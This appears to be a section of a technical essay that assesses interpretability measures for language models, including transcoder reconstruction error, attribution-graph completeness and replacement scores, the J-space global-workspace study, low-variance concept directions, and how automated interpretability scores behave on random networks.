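In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a language model with 18 layers, their largest transcoder had 10 million latents, of which an average of 88 were active per token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When they replaced all of the model's MLPs with this transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts.

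The test included only prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But the result shows how small errors add up. If the error in each of the model's 17 MLP layers had an independent 4% chance of changing the answer, the answer would stay the same only half the time.

The computation in larger models seems harder to capture. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7%, even with an average of 235 latents active per token.

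Agreement on the most likely token may also be too weak a test of whether a replacement preserves the model's computation. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest part of a model's computational graph that approximates its output. They found that a small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the most likely tokens in the output distribution. A replacement could therefore predict the same top token as the model while missing much of the computation outside that subgraph.

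### Error terms in a traced circuit

To study how a model answers a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the transcoder's errors by adding the missing part of each MLP output back as a fixed term. They also keep the original model's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, and the size of the corrections shows how much the latents do not capture.

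The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, active latents, error terms and possible outputs, and its links show how much each node contributes to another. Error nodes contribute to later nodes, but the graph doesn't show where their own values come from.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on errors. Both start from the absolute strengths of the links, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these scaled links, then the total influence of one node on another, along paths of every length, is an entry of

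$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output. It equals the chance that a random walk ends at a token if it starts at the output and steps backwards, choosing each input in proportion to its strength. Every walk ends at either a token or an error node, because these have no inputs. The completeness score is the average share of a node's inputs that comes from tokens or latents instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output strongly.

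If every node receives a fifth of its input from errors, the completeness score is 0.80 regardless of path length. But the chance of tracing a path from the output back to the tokens without reaching an error is 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four.

Ameisen and colleagues show this difference on one example prompt. A graph built with the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

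The separate transcoders produce longer paths, averaging 3.7 steps on another prompt, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer version. With these lengths and the two completeness scores, the simple calculation gives replacement scores of about 0.40 for the separate transcoders and 0.60 for the cross-layer version, so path length alone could explain most of the gap.

On a prompt about capitals, the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven steps, all latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may use some of the steps that their method skips. If it does, a graph can get a better score because it describes a simpler process than the one in the model.

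### What a person actually gets to read

Even these graphs are too large to read, so the group removes the least influential nodes. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, keeping 236 nodes gave a completeness of 0.87. The default setting kept 55 nodes and gave 0.70, and keeping 27 gave 0.58. The researchers then combine related latents by hand and leave out parts they consider obvious. They deliberately do not score the simplified diagrams.

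The scores also leave out how the model computes its attention patterns. The graphs show what information attention moves between tokens, but not why it moves that information. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It does not show how attention found that word by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". Because the graphs treat the attention pattern as fixed, the scores do not count this gap as an error, and a graph could score 1.0 without explaining how the model found the answer.

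In other cases, the error terms do show that the method has failed. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal.

To test whether the links in the graph match those in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the original model and the corrected replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about links between nearby layers than about long chains of links.

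In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They estimate that it gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is their own judgement of a tool they built, on prompts they chose, but it may be the most useful figure for someone who wants to know what to expect from the method.

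The measures so far compare as follows:

| Measure | Result | What the researchers tested | What it does not penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 98.2% | SAE at one layer of GPT-4 | Errors that are small beside the effect of zeroing the layer |
| Equivalent training compute | 10% | The same SAE | Latents that nobody can interpret |
| Variance explained | 88.5% | Transcoder for an 18-layer model | Missing directions that matter but have little variance |
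| Same most likely token | 50% | The same transcoder, replacing all MLPs | Changes to less likely tokens |
| Completeness | 0.80 | One prompt's graph | Errors that build up along a path |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | The same graph | Unexplained attention |
| Satisfying insight | About 25% of prompts | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Mechanisms missing from a successful case |

Multiplying these figures would not give an overall share, because they describe different models and count different things. The higher figures mostly average over many small parts. The lower ones depend on the parts working together, so knowing most of the parts does not explain the result.

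### The J-space

Anthropic's July 2026 study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives strong evidence that function is not spread evenly over the variance. The share of variance explained may therefore be a poor summary of how much of the model's computation a method captures.

The researchers looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they computed the average effect of a small change in the activation $h_\ell$ on the final activations at the same position and at later ones:

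$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

They averaged over a thousand prompts so that effects specific to one text would mostly cancel. Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space consists of all sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights.

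In the middle layers, a median of about 25 of the directions were active at a time. Together, they explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activations' variance than the same number of random directions did.

To compare the J-space with everything outside it, the researchers asked the model to "Tell me about" a concept and recorded the activation just before the answer. They subtracted the average for 100 other concepts to get a vector for that concept. The J-space part of this vector held only 6–7% of its variance. They then told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to replace the chosen sport with another by swapping either the J-space part of the vector or the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for swapping the rest, which held about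 93% of the variance.

A second experiment tested words that the model uses but doesn't output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider first. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 prompts with such a hidden step, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept's vector changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest of the vector, which is the larger part, did so in 28%. That fell to 6% when the researchers also prevented this swap from altering the J-space in any layer, so the rest of the vector evidently affects the answer mostly by changing the J-space part.

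The study also suggests how such a small component can have so much influence. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. If a component holds 6.5% of the variance and the next step makes it ten times as long while the rest keeps its length, its variance grows by a factor of 100 and it then holds about 87% of the total. An MLP is more complicated than this, but the calculation shows why a component's size at one layer is a poor guide to its effect on the next.

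### What the rest of the activation does

The other 90% of the variance also contributes to the model's computation. The researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step to nearly zero. Predictions at most positions in ordinary text changed much less, and the model could still judge the sentiment of a text, find a stated answer in a passage and tell whether a sentence was grammatical.

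The same information can also lie inside the J-space for one task and outside it for another. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, but no numbers appeared among the active J-space directions. When the researchers asked it how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping those in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

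This connects the J-space with the character-count curve from the previous section. A property that the model uses all the time can have a clear geometric representation without being available as a word.

In the study's comparison of SAE latents with the J-space, only a small fraction of the latents pointed along J-space directions. Most of the others concerned syntax and "bookkeeping", such as parts of speech or the position in a line. Many of these low-level latents can still be named, so a latent can be interpretable even if it lies outside the J-space.

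For the dictionaries in earlier sections, the same 10% reconstruction error could therefore matter very little or a great deal. The missing part might consist of details about punctuation, or it might include nearly everything the model needs for a hidden step of reasoning.

### How far the J-space results can be trusted

The researchers rescaled all the changes to the same length before making the swap, so the 59% and 5% do not measure what the two parts contribute at their natural sizes. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling enlarged it almost four times as much as the other part. The comparison shows that the J-space directions are far more effective for a given length. In an experiment where the researchers inserted a concept and asked the model what it detected, the part outside the J-space had little effect even at several times the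 strength, which partly answers the concern about rescaling.

The naming test is also nearly circular. The J-space directions are defined as the ones that make the model say particular words, so we would expect them to control which sport the model names. The hidden-step experiments are better evidence because the intermediate word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Even there, the swap might work only because the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar, so that replacing "France" also pushes the model towards another capital. The researchers tested this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model computes the intermediate concept first. But in an independent replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts, so this result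 may not rule out the similarity explanation in every case.

Reasoning and ordinary prediction are also less clearly separated than the main result suggests. Removing the J-space directions hurt summarising, translation and trivia too. Trivia questions mostly require recalling a fact, which the study elsewhere lists among the tasks that don't need the J-space. Perhaps the model needs the J-space to produce an answer from memory but not to recognise one on the page.

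The 10% figure applies to this approximation. The method has only one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so it can miss concepts that need several tokens, and averaging over prompts makes the directions noisy. In some layers, the SAE latents best aligned with the J-space were amplified more than the J-space directions themselves. The model's real working memory, if it has one, may therefore be somewhat larger than the J-space or lie along slightly different directions.

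Despite these objections, variance is still a poor measure of function. Even if the true advantage of the J-space were much smaller, it would still account for a larger share of the model's function than its fifteenth of the variance.

### Does meaning sit in low-variance directions?

*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reports evidence from 17 open models that meaning generally lies in directions with little variance. The paper measures variance across the model's output vectors, not its activations. Each token has one output vector, which the model compares with its final activation to score that token as a possible next token. These vectors differ a lot along a high-variance direction, so a small change to the final activation in that direction changes many tokens' scores.

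They took 27 contrasts, such as male and female or country and capital, and computed a concept vector for each by averaging the differences between the final-layer activations of the paired words. They then sorted all directions from highest to lowest variance and, in that order, added up how much of each concept vector's squared length lay along them. The directions needed to cover half of the squared length held 93% of the variance for the concept vectors, compared with 76% on average for a random vector, so the concepts lay disproportionately in low-variance directions.

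Subtracting one word's activation from another's could produce this result by itself, because whatever the two words share cancels out. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with directions from SAEs in three models and from trained classifiers in two. They found the same tendency, but its strength varied. In Llama-3.2-3B, the original measure gave 77% for both concepts and random vectors, although a second measure, which uses the whole curve, still showed the tendency.

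Acharya and colleagues also found that the high-variance directions predict a word's part of speech better than the low-variance ones in six of eight models, while the other two, both from the Qwen 2.5 family, showed the reverse. In Gemma and Llama models, adding a concept vector's high-variance part disrupted the model's predictions more than adding its low-variance part. They suggest that models may represent concepts where the concepts can change without disturbing grammar.

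The study's list of concepts makes this hard to accept as a general rule. Sixteen of the 27 are grammatical contrasts, such as verb forms, and the verb forms lean towards low-variance directions about as much as the semantic concepts do. The study therefore shows that differences between paired words tend to lie in these directions, whether or not they are differences in meaning. It also tested words in isolation at the final layer, where preparing the output matters most.

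This study gives another reason to check what a direction does before dismissing it as small, but it doesn't show that an SAE's unexplained variance contains the meaning.

### Do interpretability scores reflect what a model has learned?

The loss and influence measures quantify how much a set of units matters, but not whether anyone understands those units. To assess understanding, researchers label each latent and score the label by how well it predicts when the latent fires.

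*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on networks with random weights can yield latents that score about as well as those from trained networks. The random networks have learned nothing about language, so a score that measures learned computation should be low for them.

In an untrained network, each token still starts with its own vector, and every layer only adds to it. The vectors for "bridge" therefore remain recognisable, and an SAE can learn a latent that fires on that word and can be labelled perfectly. Random attention also mixes in vectors from earlier tokens, so activations on French text will differ from those on English text. An SAE could then learn a latent for French from this real pattern in the text, even though the network can't predict a single French word.

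Together with the partly frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, this suggests that latents can be readable even when the model is untrained or the dictionary is only partly trained, as long as the text has patterns.

Defenders of SAEs can reply that an average score hides differences in what the latents represent. A random network should mostly produce latents for single words and broad topics. It cannot produce one that detects a bug in code or the planned rhyme at the end of a line of verse, and researchers have found both in trained models. Ameisen and colleagues also found richer abstractions in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in their 18-layer model. I find this reply convincing for latents that have passed causal tests, but not for the thousands of others whose only evidence is a label.

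Labels can also score well because they are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired on "stop" only after "don't" or "can't", but an explanation that covered every "stop" received a high score. If one in ten occurrences of "stop" follows those words, this explanation catches every firing, but nine in ten of the firings it predicts don't happen.

Traced circuits have the reverse problem, in which a latent can represent something narrower than its label. Ameisen and colleagues often label a latent by the word it makes the model say. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, so each "say during" latent covers only some of the cases where the model says "during".

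Loss recovered and equivalent compute don't have the same weakness, because they depend on what the model has learned. An untrained model predicts almost at random, so replacing its activations can't make it much worse, and it has no training compute to lose. Swapping concepts doesn't work on an untrained model either, because there is no correct answer to redirect. But in all these tests, a unit counts fully even if nobody can name what it represents. A fair estimate of how much we understand would have to apply both standards to the same units, for example by keeping only the latents whose labels pass a strict test and measuring how much of the model's performance remains.
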